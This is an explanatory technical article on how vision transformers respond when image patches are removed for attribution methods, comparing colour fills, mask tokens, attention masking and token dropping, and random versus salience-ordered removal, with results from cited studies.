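# Removing image patches from vision transformers: how removal order and stand-ins for missing input change the output

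## Why do explanation methods remove patches, and what should happen when they do?

An image classifier is a trained model that takes an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "beagle" or "flatworm". Many methods explain a classifier's output by removing part of the image, running the classifier again and measuring how much the output changes. A vision transformer is a type of neural network that divides every image into small squares, called patches, so the patch is the natural unit to remove. Because a pixel always has some value, it can't simply be deleted. Each method therefore needs a stand-in for the missing part, such as a black square, and the stand-in can itself change the output.

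Jain, Salman and colleagues illustrate patch removal in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) with a photo of a dog in its owner's arms. Suppose a classifier gives the right breed a probability of 0.90. If most training photos of that breed show people carrying the dog, the owner's hands and sleeves may have raised the score. To check, one can cover the owner and run the classifier again. A score that stays near 0.90 suggests that the owner contributed little, while a fall to 0.40 suggests that the owner contributed a lot. The same check works for the snout, the paws or the background. But a fall is evidence that the owner contributed only if the cover did nothing except hide the owner.

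Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace this way of reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for a cause by comparing a case that has the suspected factor with one that lacks it. They count 26 explanation methods that work by removing features, and describe each by three choices: how it removes features, which model output it measures, and how it summarizes the results into an explanation. The first choice includes what stands in for the removed features.

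### How a vision transformer processes an image

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the vision transformer (ViT) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They changed the transformer, which other researchers had designed for text, as little as possible, using image patches in place of words. Cutting an image of height H and width W into squares of side P gives N = HW/P² patches. The usual input is 224 by 224 pixels and the usual patch is 16 by 16, which makes 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches.

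1. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. The model multiplies them by a learned matrix E to get a vector of fixed length (also 768 in the "Base" size of the model).
2. It adds a learned position vector, different for each of the 196 places in the grid. The result is a token. Without this step the later layers would have no record of where a patch came from.
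3. It puts one extra learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence, which now has 197 members: [class; p₁E; p₂E; …; p₁₉₆E] + positions.
4. The sequence passes through a stack of layers, 12 in the Base model. Each layer has a self-attention step, which mixes information between tokens, and a small feedforward network, which works on every token separately.
5. A final classification head turns the last state of the class token into class probabilities.

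Self-attention is the only step in which information from one patch can reach another patch or the class token, so it matters most when patches are removed. The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. It compares each query with every key, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one for each query. Each token then receives the weighted sum of all the values. If the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, the weights are A = softmax(QKᵀ/√h), where h is the number of entries in a key vector, and the output is AV. When token i gives weight to token j, researchers say i "attends to" j.

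A vision transformer's computation works with any number of tokens. A convolutional network, the older standard design for images, slides small filters across the pixel grid and computes each new value from a neighbourhood of old ones, so every position in the grid must hold some number. As Jain and colleagues put it, one cannot leave a "hole" for such a network to ignore. The only option is to replace the region's pixels with other values. One can do that with a vision transformer too, but one can also change the computation, either by leaving the removed patches' tokens out of the sequence (token dropping) or by keeping them in and stopping all other tokens from attending to them (attention masking).

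### What the methods do with removal

An attribution gives each patch a score meant to measure how much that patch contributed to a prediction. A missing-input approximation is any way of simulating a patch's absence, whether by replacing its pixels or by changing the model's computation. Most removal-based attribution methods apply such an approximation many times and compute the scores from the model's outputs.

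The simplest method, occlusion, removes one patch at a time and uses the drop in the class score as that patch's attribution. LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, *Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016) greys out random combinations of regions and fits a weighted linear model to the resulting scores, with one coefficient per region. A patch's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is the average change in the score when that patch joins a set of other patches, taken over all the sets it could join. A deletion test evaluates an existing attribution by removing the patches it ranks highest first, and counts a fast fall in the class score as evidence that the attribution is right.

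Occlusion takes little compute but misses a good deal, because patches contain overlapping information. If one of the dog's ears is hidden, the model may still recognize the breed from the other, so each ear scores near zero even though the pair matters. LIME and Shapley values address this by removing many patches together, but their scores then depend largely on images with big parts missing, where the stand-in has the most influence.

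With 196 patches there are 2¹⁹⁶ possible sets of missing patches, or about 10⁵⁹, so no experiment can try them all. Some methods draw sets at random. Others follow a fixed removal order from the full image to an empty one. Each step adds one patch to the missing set, so the sets are nested and the whole run needs only 197 evaluations. Jain and colleagues compare three orders: random, most salient first and least salient first. Salience is a rough score of how much a region stands out. They took it from the saliency map of a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, averaged it over each patch and used the same order for every model. They treat salience only as a heuristic for finding the foreground, where salient regions tend to lie. When the order comes from an attribution instead, the two directions are most relevant first and least relevant first.

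A deletion curve plots the class score against the number of patches removed in a given order. An insertion curve starts from an empty image and adds the patches back. In *RISE* (2018), Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed the areas under both curves as automatic measures of explanation quality. A good explanation has a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve.

### The ideal output

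What ought a classifier to return for the dog photo once the owner is out of view? In general it should not return the original output, since some information has gone. Jain and colleagues ask for a "best-effort" prediction from the features that remain. Covert, Kim and Lee give the phrase an exact meaning in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022): the best-effort prediction is the average full-image prediction over all images that share the visible patches. With f for the classifier and x for an image, it is

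E[f(x) | visible patches].

The best-effort prediction is the classifier's average output over every photo that contains exactly these visible patches, weighted by how common each photo is. Suppose a person fills the hidden area in 80 percent of them, where the classifier gives the breed 0.90, and a sofa or cushion fills it in the other 20 percent, where the classifier gives 0.70. The average is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.86, so hiding this owner should lower the breed's probability by 0.04. If nothing is hidden, the average covers one image and equals the ordinary output, but if everything is hidden, it covers the whole dataset and, for a good classifier, comes close to each class's share of the data.

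*Explaining by Removing*, by Covert and colleagues, gives a reason to prefer this average to other rules. It proves that the average is the only way to extend a classifier to partial inputs that obeys the laws of probability and fits the distribution of the data. If f(x) is the true probability of each class given the full image, then averaging it over the hidden part, given the visible part, yields the true probability given the visible part alone. A black fill also gives coherent probabilities, but only under the assumption that the hidden part is always black. A blur does not fully remove the hidden part, because the output still depends on its pixels.

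The same paper acknowledges that, under this definition, a feature can look important even though the classifier never uses it. Suppose a classifier scores dogs from the head alone and ignores leashes. If the head is hidden and a leash is visible, the best-effort probability of "dog" goes up, because most photos with a leash in that spot have a dog's head in the gap. The leash therefore gets a positive attribution. Someone who wants to know how the model computes its output may therefore prefer a different rule, such as filling the gap with content drawn without regard to what is visible. That rule gives the leash zero attribution, but it also produces collages unlike any real photo, and the classifier's output on them is hard to trust. The best-effort prediction is the clearer standard for judging whether a stand-in has distorted an output.

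### Why a partial image is a strange input

Nobody can compute the best-effort prediction directly. That would require many photos that are identical in, say, 120 patches and differ in the other 76, but a real dataset normally contains only one photo with those 120 patches, the original. In practice, researchers give the classifier a single partial image and hope that the output is close to the average over such photos.

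An ordinary classifier gives little reason for that hope. ImageNet is the standard dataset for this work, and its most widely used version has about 1.28 million training photos in 1,000 classes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) notes that models tend to generalise well when new inputs come from the same distribution as the training set, and usually work much worse when conditions change. A photo with 76 black squares on a regular grid does not come from that distribution. The model was never trained to treat a black square as "unknown", so it processes the square like any other image content, with straight edges and sharp corners, and the square can count as evidence for a class. In the insertion test, for example, Petsiuk and colleagues note that if the first region to appear on a plain canvas is oval, the classifier may return "balloon" with high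 probability.

Token dropping and attention masking add no false content of this kind, but they still give the model unfamiliar input, because a standard vision transformer has only ever processed all 196 patches at once. In their work on vision transformers, Covert and colleagues call such partial inputs "off-manifold", meaning outside the region that real images occupy, and warn that predictions on them may not behave as desired.

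### Two causes of a changed output

Write g for the classifier's output on the partial image under some stand-in. The total change then splits into two terms:

g − f(x) = (best-effort − f(x)) + (g − best-effort).

The first bracket is the effect of lost information, which an explanation is meant to measure. The second is the error that the stand-in adds. Missingness bias is the systematic part of that error, the change in output that would not occur if the information were simply missing. In the dog photo, a black cover lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.40, a fall of 0.50. If the best-effort prediction is 0.86, lost information accounts for 0.04 of the fall and the cover for 0.46. A reader who sees only the total fall will wrongly conclude that the owner was decisive for the score.

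The same thing happened with a medical model, where errors matter more. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer to find tumours in brain scans. The model correctly labelled one scan "tumor", but labelled it "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible. This is a single example chosen to illustrate the problem, but loss of information is a poor explanation for the change, since the main evidence was still there.

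On real images nobody knows the best-effort value, so researchers cannot read off the two terms. They rely on indirect measures:

- Flip rate is the share of images whose top predicted class changes after removal.
- Class skew is the shift, over a whole dataset, in how often the model predicts each class. Jain and colleagues track it by entropy, which falls when the predictions pile up on a few classes. Sridhar and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the class frequencies after and before removal.
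- KL divergence from the full-image prediction compares all the class probabilities for one image before and after removal. It is zero when they are identical.
- Accuracy is the share of images whose top predicted class matches the correct label.
- WordNet similarity is the closeness of the old and new labels in WordNet, a hierarchy of nouns that also organises the ImageNet categories. Jain and colleagues compute it only for images whose prediction flips. From "flatworm" to "sea slug" is a short distance, and from "flatworm" to "jigsaw puzzle" a long one.

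Even a perfect stand-in would not score perfectly on all of these measures. A flip is the right result when the missing patches contained the dog, so a high flip rate is more suspicious when the least salient patches are removed first. The KL divergence from the full-image prediction also combines the effect of lost information with the stand-in's bias. Covert, Kim and Lee show that, averaged over the images that share the visible patches, it equals the divergence between the best-effort prediction and g, plus a constant that does not depend on the stand-in. The absolute value is therefore a poor measure of bias, but comparing the values for two stand-ins on the same patches shows which is closer to the ideal.

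Class skew seems to be the clearest sign of bias, but the published measures can show skew without bias because they count only the top class for each image. If the choice of patches does not depend on the image, the best-effort predictions have the same average class probabilities over the dataset as the full-image predictions, so lost information cannot change that average. It can still change the count of top classes. If 60 percent of a set of scans are healthy and every patch is hidden, an ideal model would give "healthy" a probability of 0.60 for every scan. The share of scans counted as healthy would then rise from 60 to 100 percent without any bias.

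## What does the transformer compute when a patch is blacked out, masked or dropped?

The amount of bias a stand-in causes depends on what it leaves in the computation. A patch enters the model as pixels, becomes a token, and then supplies a key and a value to the other tokens through self-attention. A fill changes the pixels, a zeroed embedding or a mask token replaces the token, and attention masking and token dropping stop the other tokens from attending to it.

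### Filling the patch with a colour or noise

Suppose we black out a patch that shows the owner's sleeve in the dog photo. The model still turns the patch into a token, using the same matrix E as for any other patch and the position vector for that place in the grid. Softmax weights are always positive, so every other token gives the black patch some weight and receives some of its value vector. Blacking out the patch therefore removes the sleeve but adds new information, roughly that there is a black square at row 9, column 4.

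The black token also attends to the others, so it collects content from the visible patches in the first layer and can pass that content back in the second. A filled region can end up holding a lot of this content. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, studied classifiers that divide an object into parts, such as a bird's head and wings, and report how much evidence each part supplied. When they filled one part with the mean colour and reran the models, existing models in the examples they show still attributed 75 to 95 percent of the original evidence to that part. Nearly all of it must have come from the rest of the image. Their own model, which processes each part separately, retained 3 percent, which could only come from the fill.

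What a fill contributes depends on its colour. Because E is linear, a patch of one solid colour (r, g, b) gets the content vector

r·e_R + g·e_G + b·e_B,

where e_R is the sum of the 256 rows of E that multiply red values, and e_G and e_B are the same sums for green and blue. All patches with the same fill therefore get the same content vector, and their tokens differ only by position. Besides black, Jain and colleagues tried the dataset's mean colour, one random colour per image, and a separate random colour for every pixel. A random colour per image changes the shared content vector from photo to photo. Random pixels give each patch a different vector, equal to that of their average colour plus a random remainder. That remainder comes from harsh pixel-to-pixel contrast, which photographs rarely contain.

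### Why "zero" can mean black or the mean colour

Software normalises an image before the model processes it. From each colour channel it subtracts a mean μ, and it divides the result by a standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ)/σ.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the usual ImageNet means are 0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue, and the standard deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. A black pixel is 0 in every channel, so after normalisation it enters the model as (−2.12, −2.04, −1.80), the lowest possible value in each channel. A pixel enters as (0, 0, 0) only if its colour equals the three means, which make a slightly warm mid-grey. Setting pixels to zero therefore paints them black if done before normalisation and mid-grey if done afterwards.

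In one test, *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removes all 196 patches one by one and describes them as "masked to zero", which could mean either black or the channel means. Sridhar and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by calling their standard fill "zero-valued (black)" and testing the channel means as a separate fill.

The two fills give the model quite different tokens. With the mean colour, the product of the pixels and E is zero, so the token holds only its position vector and, in many implementations, a learned constant. With black, the product can be large. The usual argument for black, according to Jain and colleagues, is that inputs near zero are roughly neutral for a simple model. They object that the choice is still arbitrary if only part of the image is black or if the model adds constants. Normalisation weakens the argument further, because a black pixel is no longer near zero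 when it reaches the model.

### Blurred, borrowed and generated content

Unlike a solid colour, blur replaces the hidden pixels with new ones that depend on them. Jain and colleagues used a Gaussian blur with a window of 21 by 21 pixels and a standard deviation of 10, which removes fine texture but keeps the overall colour and any large shapes. Part of the hidden content therefore still reaches the other tokens. Even when they blurred whole images, they could roughly tell the label by eye. Blacking out all 196 patches gives the same output for every photo, as removing everything should, but after blurring them all the output still varies from photo to photo. The window is also wider than a 16-pixel patch, so each blurred patch contains some of its neighbours.

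Another option is to paste in a patch from a different image, as Covert and colleagues did in one of their comparisons. The model was trained on tokens of this kind, but the borrowed patch adds its own evidence, so a piece of wheel counts as evidence of a wheel. Averaging the output over many borrowed patches can even this out. The average then approximates the rule that fills the gap without regard to what is visible, rather than the best-effort prediction.

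The donor can be the same image. In *Cloak*, Piseno, Tevet and Liu (2026) train a robot's control model with the gripper hidden from the robot's camera. They fill the gripper's pixels from a copy of the image shifted by between one third and two thirds of its height and width, because a solid colour or noise would not match the pixels the model receives in use. This is sensible for training a robot, but in an explanation the shifted copy could place a second snout over the owner's sleeve.

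Generated infill uses a second model to fill the gap with plausible content. If that model were perfect, averaging the classifier's output over many infills would give the best-effort prediction. A single infill gives only one of the outputs in that average. If the dog's head is hidden and the generator fills in another dog's head, the score may hardly change. The result also depends on the generator's faults. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) left out infill for that reason when it compared six stand-ins in a vision-language model, which answers questions about images.

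### Zeroed embeddings and mask tokens

Another way to remove a patch is to leave its pixels unchanged and set its token to zero after adding the position vector. This erases the position vector too, which the token keeps when only the pixels are set to zero. Covert and colleagues tested the two methods separately.

A zero token still affects attention. Suppose its query, key and value are all zero, although in practice learned constants inside the layer add something to each. Any query multiplied by a zero key gives a score of 0, which the softmax turns into e⁰ = 1 before dividing by the total. The zero token therefore receives a share of the attention, which reduces the contribution of every other token, while its own zero value adds nothing. Its zero query gives all tokens equal scores, so it receives the plain average of their values and is no longer zero by the second layer.

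A mask token is a learned vector that stands for "missing". Language models such as BERT learn one during training, when they have to fill in hidden words. Like a filled patch, a mask token receives attention and contributes a value, but because it marks missing input during training, the model can learn to discount it. An ordinary image classifier has no mask token, but fine-tuning can give it one. Covert and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model on zeroed patches amounts to giving it a fixed mask token, because a zeroed patch always produces the same content vector.

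Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues used two other substitutes of this kind: their model's padding embedding and the average embedding over the dataset. They also tested "patch drop", which replaces a token with the one at the same position in an all-black or all-grey copy of the image. Unlike token dropping, this keeps the sequence at its full length.

### Masking before and after the softmax

Attention masking leaves the removed token in the sequence but takes it out of the softmax. Before the softmax, one adds a matrix M to the scores:

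A = softmax(QKᵀ/√h + M),

where M has −∞ in the column of every removed token and 0 elsewhere. Since e to the power −∞ is 0, no token gives the removed one any weight. In code, a large negative number does the job of −∞.

Suppose a token's scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each by that total gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The table compares ways of removing the third token. For the fill, suppose the new pixels raise the third token's score from 0 to 1.5.

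| Treatment of the third token | First weight | Second weight | Third weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1 |
| Filled, new score 1.5 | 0.506 | 0.186 | 0.307 | 1 |
| Masked before the softmax | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | 1 |
| Zeroed after the softmax | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0 | 0.910 |

So a fill can draw more attention than the content it replaced. Masking the third token before the softmax divides all the attention weight between the first two, in the same proportion as before. Zeroing the third weight after the softmax leaves the other two unchanged, so they add up to only 0.91 and the output shrinks.

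Zeroing after the softmax also lets the hidden patch influence the result, because it removes the patch's value but leaves its score in the total that the softmax divides by. If the hidden patch had scored 3 instead of 0, the first two weights would have been 0.245 and 0.090, so the other tokens would have received about a third of the usual weight.

Covert and colleagues included this version in their comparison because programmers often implement dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, in the same place. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) likewise removes tokens by zeroing their columns in the attention matrices. The weights in each affected row then add up to less than one, unless the rows are rescaled afterwards. That experiment always keeps the class token and the registers, which are extra learned tokens that belong to no patch, because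 accuracy collapses without them.

Masking before the softmax removes all of the patch's content, but it also increases the attention weights of the remaining tokens. If the removed tokens held a share w of the attention, every remaining weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − w). In the example, w is 0.090 and the factor is 1.10, but if w is 0.60, the factor is 2.5. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) warns that this rescaling makes the effect of masking in a pretrained model hard to predict, especially when the masked token drew a lot of attention.

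### Why dropping and masking give the same output

Token dropping deletes the removed patches' tokens just before the first attention layer. This gives the same class probabilities as attention masking in every layer. One can show it by following the visible tokens and the class token through both computations:

1. They enter the first layer with identical vectors, because neither method has changed them.
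2. In the attention step, a masked token has weight 0, so it adds nothing to the softmax total or to the weighted sum of values. A dropped token adds nothing because it isn't there. The results are identical.
3. The feedforward network and the normalisation steps work on each token separately, so identical vectors stay identical.
4. The same reasoning applies to each later layer. After the last one, the class token has the same state in both computations, and the classification head uses only that state.

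The masked tokens still go through all the layers, but nothing uses the results, so their own rows of the attention matrix don't affect the output. Covert and colleagues block only the columns of removed tokens, which stops other tokens from attending to them. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) blocks the rows too. Applied literally to a row that contains only −∞, the softmax formula divides zero by zero, so code has to handle such rows carefully.

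The equivalence depends on masking in every layer. A masked token keeps its own content from layer to layer, because each layer adds its result to the token instead of overwriting it. If one layer lacked the mask, this content would spread to the visible tokens in that layer.

Whether masking fully hides a patch also depends on how the model produces its output. Some vision transformers average all the patch tokens instead of using the class token. If 98 of 196 patches are masked, half of that average comes from tokens that still hold the hidden content. Covert and colleagues fix this by averaging only the unmasked tokens. In the robot model of Piseno and colleagues, a second network combines the image tokens with a text instruction, so that network has to apply the same mask.

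With either method, the hidden pixels don't affect the output, but the model still has the positions of the visible patches, and so indirectly the shape of the gap. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, occlude patches by dropping one token at a time. They argue that dropping a token makes the patch truly absent and keeps the input within the model's natural input space. The first claim holds for the patch's content. The second is plausible when 195 of 196 tokens remain, but it gets harder to defend as more are dropped, because a standard model has trained only on full sequences.

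### What goes wrong when removal comes later

Removing a token after the first layer leaves some of its content in other tokens. In the softmax example, the first layer adds 0.090 times the third token's value to the token that computed the scores, and deleting the third token afterwards doesn't undo that. Each further layer spreads the contribution more widely.

The extreme case is late masking, which *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (2023) defines as masking the main network's final features, just before pooling and classification. Aniraj and colleagues compared it with masking at the input on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most training photos show water birds on water and land birds on land. The hardest test photos swap the backgrounds, so a classifier that uses the background gets them wrong. With exact outlines of the birds as masks, accuracy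 on the hardest group was 97.2 percent with input masking and 84.0 percent with late masking. The outlines were the same, so the gap most likely arose because background content had reached the bird's tokens before the late mask was applied.

Tomczyk and colleagues estimated more roughly how much tokens absorb from one another. They took classifiers that explain their decisions in terms of image regions and processed each region alone, dropping all other patch tokens at the input. Accuracy on a standard set of 200 bird species fell by 33 to 82 percentage points. Retraining the last layers recovered part of the loss, so some of it was due to the unfamiliar input. The rest suggests that the models had been using content from outside those regions.

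It's easy to overlook that masking a token late in a model may not remove all the information about its patch. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues mask image tokens inside the language part of their model and describe this as excluding the token outright. But the image encoder has already processed the whole picture, so the remaining tokens may contain traces of the masked patch. They also used each of six stand-ins to remove all image tokens, then compared the model's answer with its answer from the text alone. Masking came closest, but this test can't detect traces in the remaining image tokens because there were none left.

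Late removal can also delete information about the whole image. In many large vision transformers, a few tokens grow far larger than the rest in the middle layers, or blocks, and hold this information. Researchers call them sink tokens because they draw a lot of attention. In *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token*, Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues (2026) kept a random 10 percent of the patch tokens and deleted the others at the start of block 0, which is ordinary token dropping, or at the start of block 3, 6 or 9.

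At block 6 the outcome depended heavily on the sinks. In the model DINOv3, the class token and four registers hold most of this information. The prediction survived in 49.4 percent of trials when the researchers kept those five tokens, but in only 3.9 percent when they deleted them as well. Another model, SigLIP 2, has no class token or registers, so its sinks form on ordinary patches. Its prediction survived in 8.7 percent of trials. This rose to 36.6 percent when Wyatt and colleagues protected the five largest of its 441 patch tokens, but only to 11.7 percent when they protected five random ones.

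This matters for explanations because removing a patch of plain background at block 6 can severely disrupt the prediction, even when the background has no bearing on the class, because its token by then holds information from other patches. This can't happen at block 0, where each token still contains only its own patch.

Late removal saves computation because the early layers run only once per image, and their stored output is reused each time the later layers are repeated. Wyatt and colleagues needed the equivalent of about 47 full runs for 1,000 random deletions at block 6, compared with 1,000 full runs for masking at the input. The method suits their question of how a model responds when tokens disappear partway through, but it doesn't show what the model would have predicted without the patch.

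### Positions, batches and regions that don't fit the grid

Position vectors have to be added before any tokens are dropped, so that each remaining token keeps the vector of its original place, as in the implementation by Jain and colleagues. If one dropped the first patch and then numbered the rest from 1 to 195, every patch would get the position vector of the place before its own, and the first patch of each lower row would get the vector for the end of the row above.

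Batching causes a second difficulty. Graphics processors handle many images at once, as a block of numbers in which every sequence has the same length. The lengths match when patches are removed in a set order, because every image loses the same number at each step, but not when the removed sets are random and differ in size. Jain and colleagues pad the shorter sequences with dummy tokens and mask those. Covert and colleagues keep all tokens for every image and mask the removed ones, which is simpler but saves no computation. With half the patches removed, dropping leaves 99 tokens, including the class token, and requires about a quarter as many attention scores as masking.

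A region may also cut across patches. Jain and colleagues tested squares of 14, 28, 32 and 56 pixels, as well as superpixels, which are irregular regions of similar colour. They dropped every token that the region touched. This guarantees that no pixel in the region reaches the model, but it also removes pixels outside the region. A square of 14 by 14 pixels that covers rows and columns 14 to 27 touches four patches, so 1,024 pixels disappear instead of 196. Blacking out the same region for a convolutional network changes only the 196 pixels, so comparisons between the two kinds of model are slightly unfair to the transformer.

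Piseno and colleagues mask a patch only if the region to be hidden covers more than half of it. With 16-pixel patches, their rule would remove only one of those four, where the square covers 144 of the 256 pixels. The square's other 52 pixels, spread over the remaining three patches, would stay visible. That may be enough to hide most of a gripper, but an explanation could then attribute the effect of those visible pixels to the wrong patch.

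### Methods that need a soft mask

Some explanation methods learn which patches to remove by gradient descent. Jain and colleagues tested one by Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi, which gives each patch a weight m between 0 and 1 and mixes the original pixels x with a baseline b, here black:

m·x + (1 − m)·b, plus a little noise.

The method adjusts the weights step by step to lower the class score while hiding as little of the image as possible. Each step depends on how the score changes when a weight m changes slightly, say from 0.50 to 0.49. A fill allows such small changes; a black fill, for example, makes the patch slightly darker. But a token is either in the sequence or not, so dropping has no values between 0 and 1 and no gradient. Jain and colleagues therefore ran this method only on a convolutional network with a black fill.

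One way around the problem is to multiply the token by m, as *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) does for text classifiers. A weight of 0 gives the zero vector, and the gradient exists everywhere in between. But the zero vector still receives a share of the attention, as described above. The paper also reports that in some transformers that average their tokens at the end, a fully masked text did not always give every class about the same probability, as it should.

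Aniraj and colleagues use a different trick, the straight-through gradient. The model computes its output with each patch either fully in or fully out, so no information leaks from the removed patches and the output is exactly that of a masked model. The training procedure computes the gradient using the soft weights instead. This gradient is only an approximation, so the search may settle on a different mask from the one an exact method would find.

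## How do predictions change when patches go at random, most salient first or least salient first?

### What a removal order changes

After removing each patch, the researcher reruns the whole classifier on the new partial image, and nothing carries over from earlier runs. The output therefore depends on which patches are missing, not on the order in which they were removed. Removing the snout from the dog photo and then the owner's sleeve gives the same score as removing the sleeve first.

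Order matters because it determines which sets of missing patches the experiment tries on the way from the full image to the empty one. Suppose an image has only three patches, A, B and C, and the class score is 4 if A or B is visible and 0 otherwise. Removing them in the order A, B, C gives the scores

4, 4, 0, 0,

starting with the full image. The order C, A, B gives

4, 4, 4, 0.

The curves differ after the second removal, when the first order has removed A and B and the second has removed C and A. Curves for any two orders start and end at the same values.

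The size of a single drop is therefore a poor guide to the importance of the patch just removed. In the first order, removing B causes the whole drop, although A is equally important. Across all six possible orders, removing A causes the drop in three and removing B causes it in the other three, so the average drop is 2 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. These averages are the Shapley values of the three patches.

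Averaging the curve over all six orders gives 4, 4, 2.67, 0. The third value is 2.67 because one in three pairs of missing patches is the pair A and B. Repeated random removal estimates this kind of average. Removal by salience instead fixes which patches are missing from each image at each step, so the result depends on how well the salience map finds the object.

For the dog photo, the best-effort prediction should fall quickly if the most salient patches go first, since the head will be among them. If the least salient patches go first, the prediction should hardly change until the removal reaches the dog. Random removal takes patches from all over the image but rarely hides the whole dog. If the dog covers 20 of the 196 patches and 98 are removed at random, the chance of removing all 20 is less than one in a million.

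The three orders also leave holes of different shapes, so they create different amounts of artificial edge when the stand-in is a fill. A 14 by 14 grid has 364 borders between patches. If a random half of the patches are black, about 183 of these borders separate black from photo, creating roughly 2,900 pixels of straight edge. One solid black half would create only 224 pixels. The salience orders usually fall in between, because salient patches tend to lie together. Random removal leaves some evidence from every part of the object but adds the most artificial edge, so a difference between two orders can come from the lost information, the edges or both.

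### Black patches in 50,000 photos

*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) measured accuracy on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet after blacking out patches either at random, from the salient foreground, or from the non-salient background. The paper used DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, to determine salience, because the class token in DINO's last layer attends mostly to the main object.

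The transformers tested came mainly from three families: the original ViT; DeiT, which has the same design but a different training recipe; and T2T, which forms its tokens differently. With a random half of the patches blacked out, DeiT-S classified 70 percent of the images correctly. ResNet-50, which has about as many parameters, classified 0.1 percent correctly, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. With 90 percent of the patches blacked out, leaving about 20 visible, the larger DeiT-B classified 37 percent correctly. The transformers also did better than ResNet-50 when the most salient or least salient patches were removed first.

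The difference also appears in the models' final features. Naseer and colleagues correlated each model's features for a partial image with its features for the full image, using the class token for the transformers and the features just before the classification layer for ResNet-50.

| Share of patches black | ResNet-50 | DeiT-B | ViT-L | T2T-24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
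| 50 percent | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 75 percent | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

With only a quarter of the image black, ResNet-50's features already had little in common with those of the full image. DeiT-B's attention maps suggest how the transformer tolerates missing patches. Its early layers attended to the whole image, including the black patches, but its later layers concentrated on the visible patches. The maps don't prove that this shift in attention preserves the prediction.

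The transformers may have had an advantage because the black squares lined up exactly with their patches, leaving each token either intact or entirely black. The researchers tested this by shifting the squares so that none matched the patch grid. The transformers still did much better than ResNet-50, although the accuracy of ViT-L, the largest model, fell noticeably. The researchers suggested that its accuracy may have fallen because it was trained without the extensive augmentation (random changes to the training photos) used for DeiT.

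Another of their tests comes closer to separating the effects of false content from those of lost information. They shrank each photo to 128 by 128 pixels and put it in a corner of a black canvas of the usual size. Two thirds of the input was then black, but the whole scene was still there, with only fine detail lost. DeiT-S classified 62.9 percent of the photos correctly, and ResNet-50 only 5.4 percent. The smaller objects may explain part of ResNet-50's poor result.

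### The same three orders with dropped tokens

Jain and colleagues asked whether a changed prediction can serve as evidence about the missing patches, whereas Naseer and colleagues asked how robust transformers are. Jain and colleagues took every fifth ImageNet validation image, 10,000 in all, and removed 16-pixel patches in each of the three orders. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50 and dropped the tokens for ViT-S, a transformer of similar size.

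The first measure was class entropy. The 1,000 classes are equally common in the validation set, so a good classifier's predictions on full images have an entropy of nearly log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Predictions spread evenly over only ten classes would have an entropy of 3.3 bits. ResNet-50's entropy fell sharply as patches were removed, and its predictions gathered on a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". ViT-S's entropy stayed high. Both results held for all three removal orders.

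Predictions drift toward crosswords and mazes because a photo with black squares at random places on a grid resembles both. A crossword is a grid of black and light squares, and a maze has straight dark walls. The classifier can also only output labels from a fixed list, which includes "crossword puzzle" but has no label for a photo with parts missing.

ResNet-50's design makes the problem worse. The network ends by averaging its features over a 7 by 7 grid, where each position covers an area of 32 by 32 pixels, or four patches. If half the patches are black at random, only about 3 of the 49 areas contain no black. The features at each position also depend on surrounding pixels, so hardly any features in the final average come only from intact parts of the photo.

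Jain and colleagues found that ResNet-50 labeled one photo of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on the order in which they removed patches. ViT-S either kept "flatworm" or changed to "sea slug", which is a reasonable guess when only part of the flatworm is visible.

The WordNet comparison shows that this photo was typical. Among images whose prediction changed, ResNet-50's new labels had little relation to the old ones by the time a quarter of the image (about 49 of the 196 patches) had been removed, while ViT-S's new labels were still related to the old ones.

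ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly in every removal order, though to varying extents, while ViT-S often kept its prediction with large parts of the image missing. The changes under least-salient-first removal are the most informative because the main object is still visible, so loss of information can explain only a small share of the early changes.

The original ResNet-50 failed to use evidence that was still in the image. Removing the background does remove some information about the class, since leashes and kennels help identify dogs, but ViT-S usually kept its prediction with the same patches missing, so what remained was enough for a classifier of similar size. Jain and colleagues also retrained a ResNet-50 on images with half the patches black, and the retrained copy changed its prediction much less often than the original.

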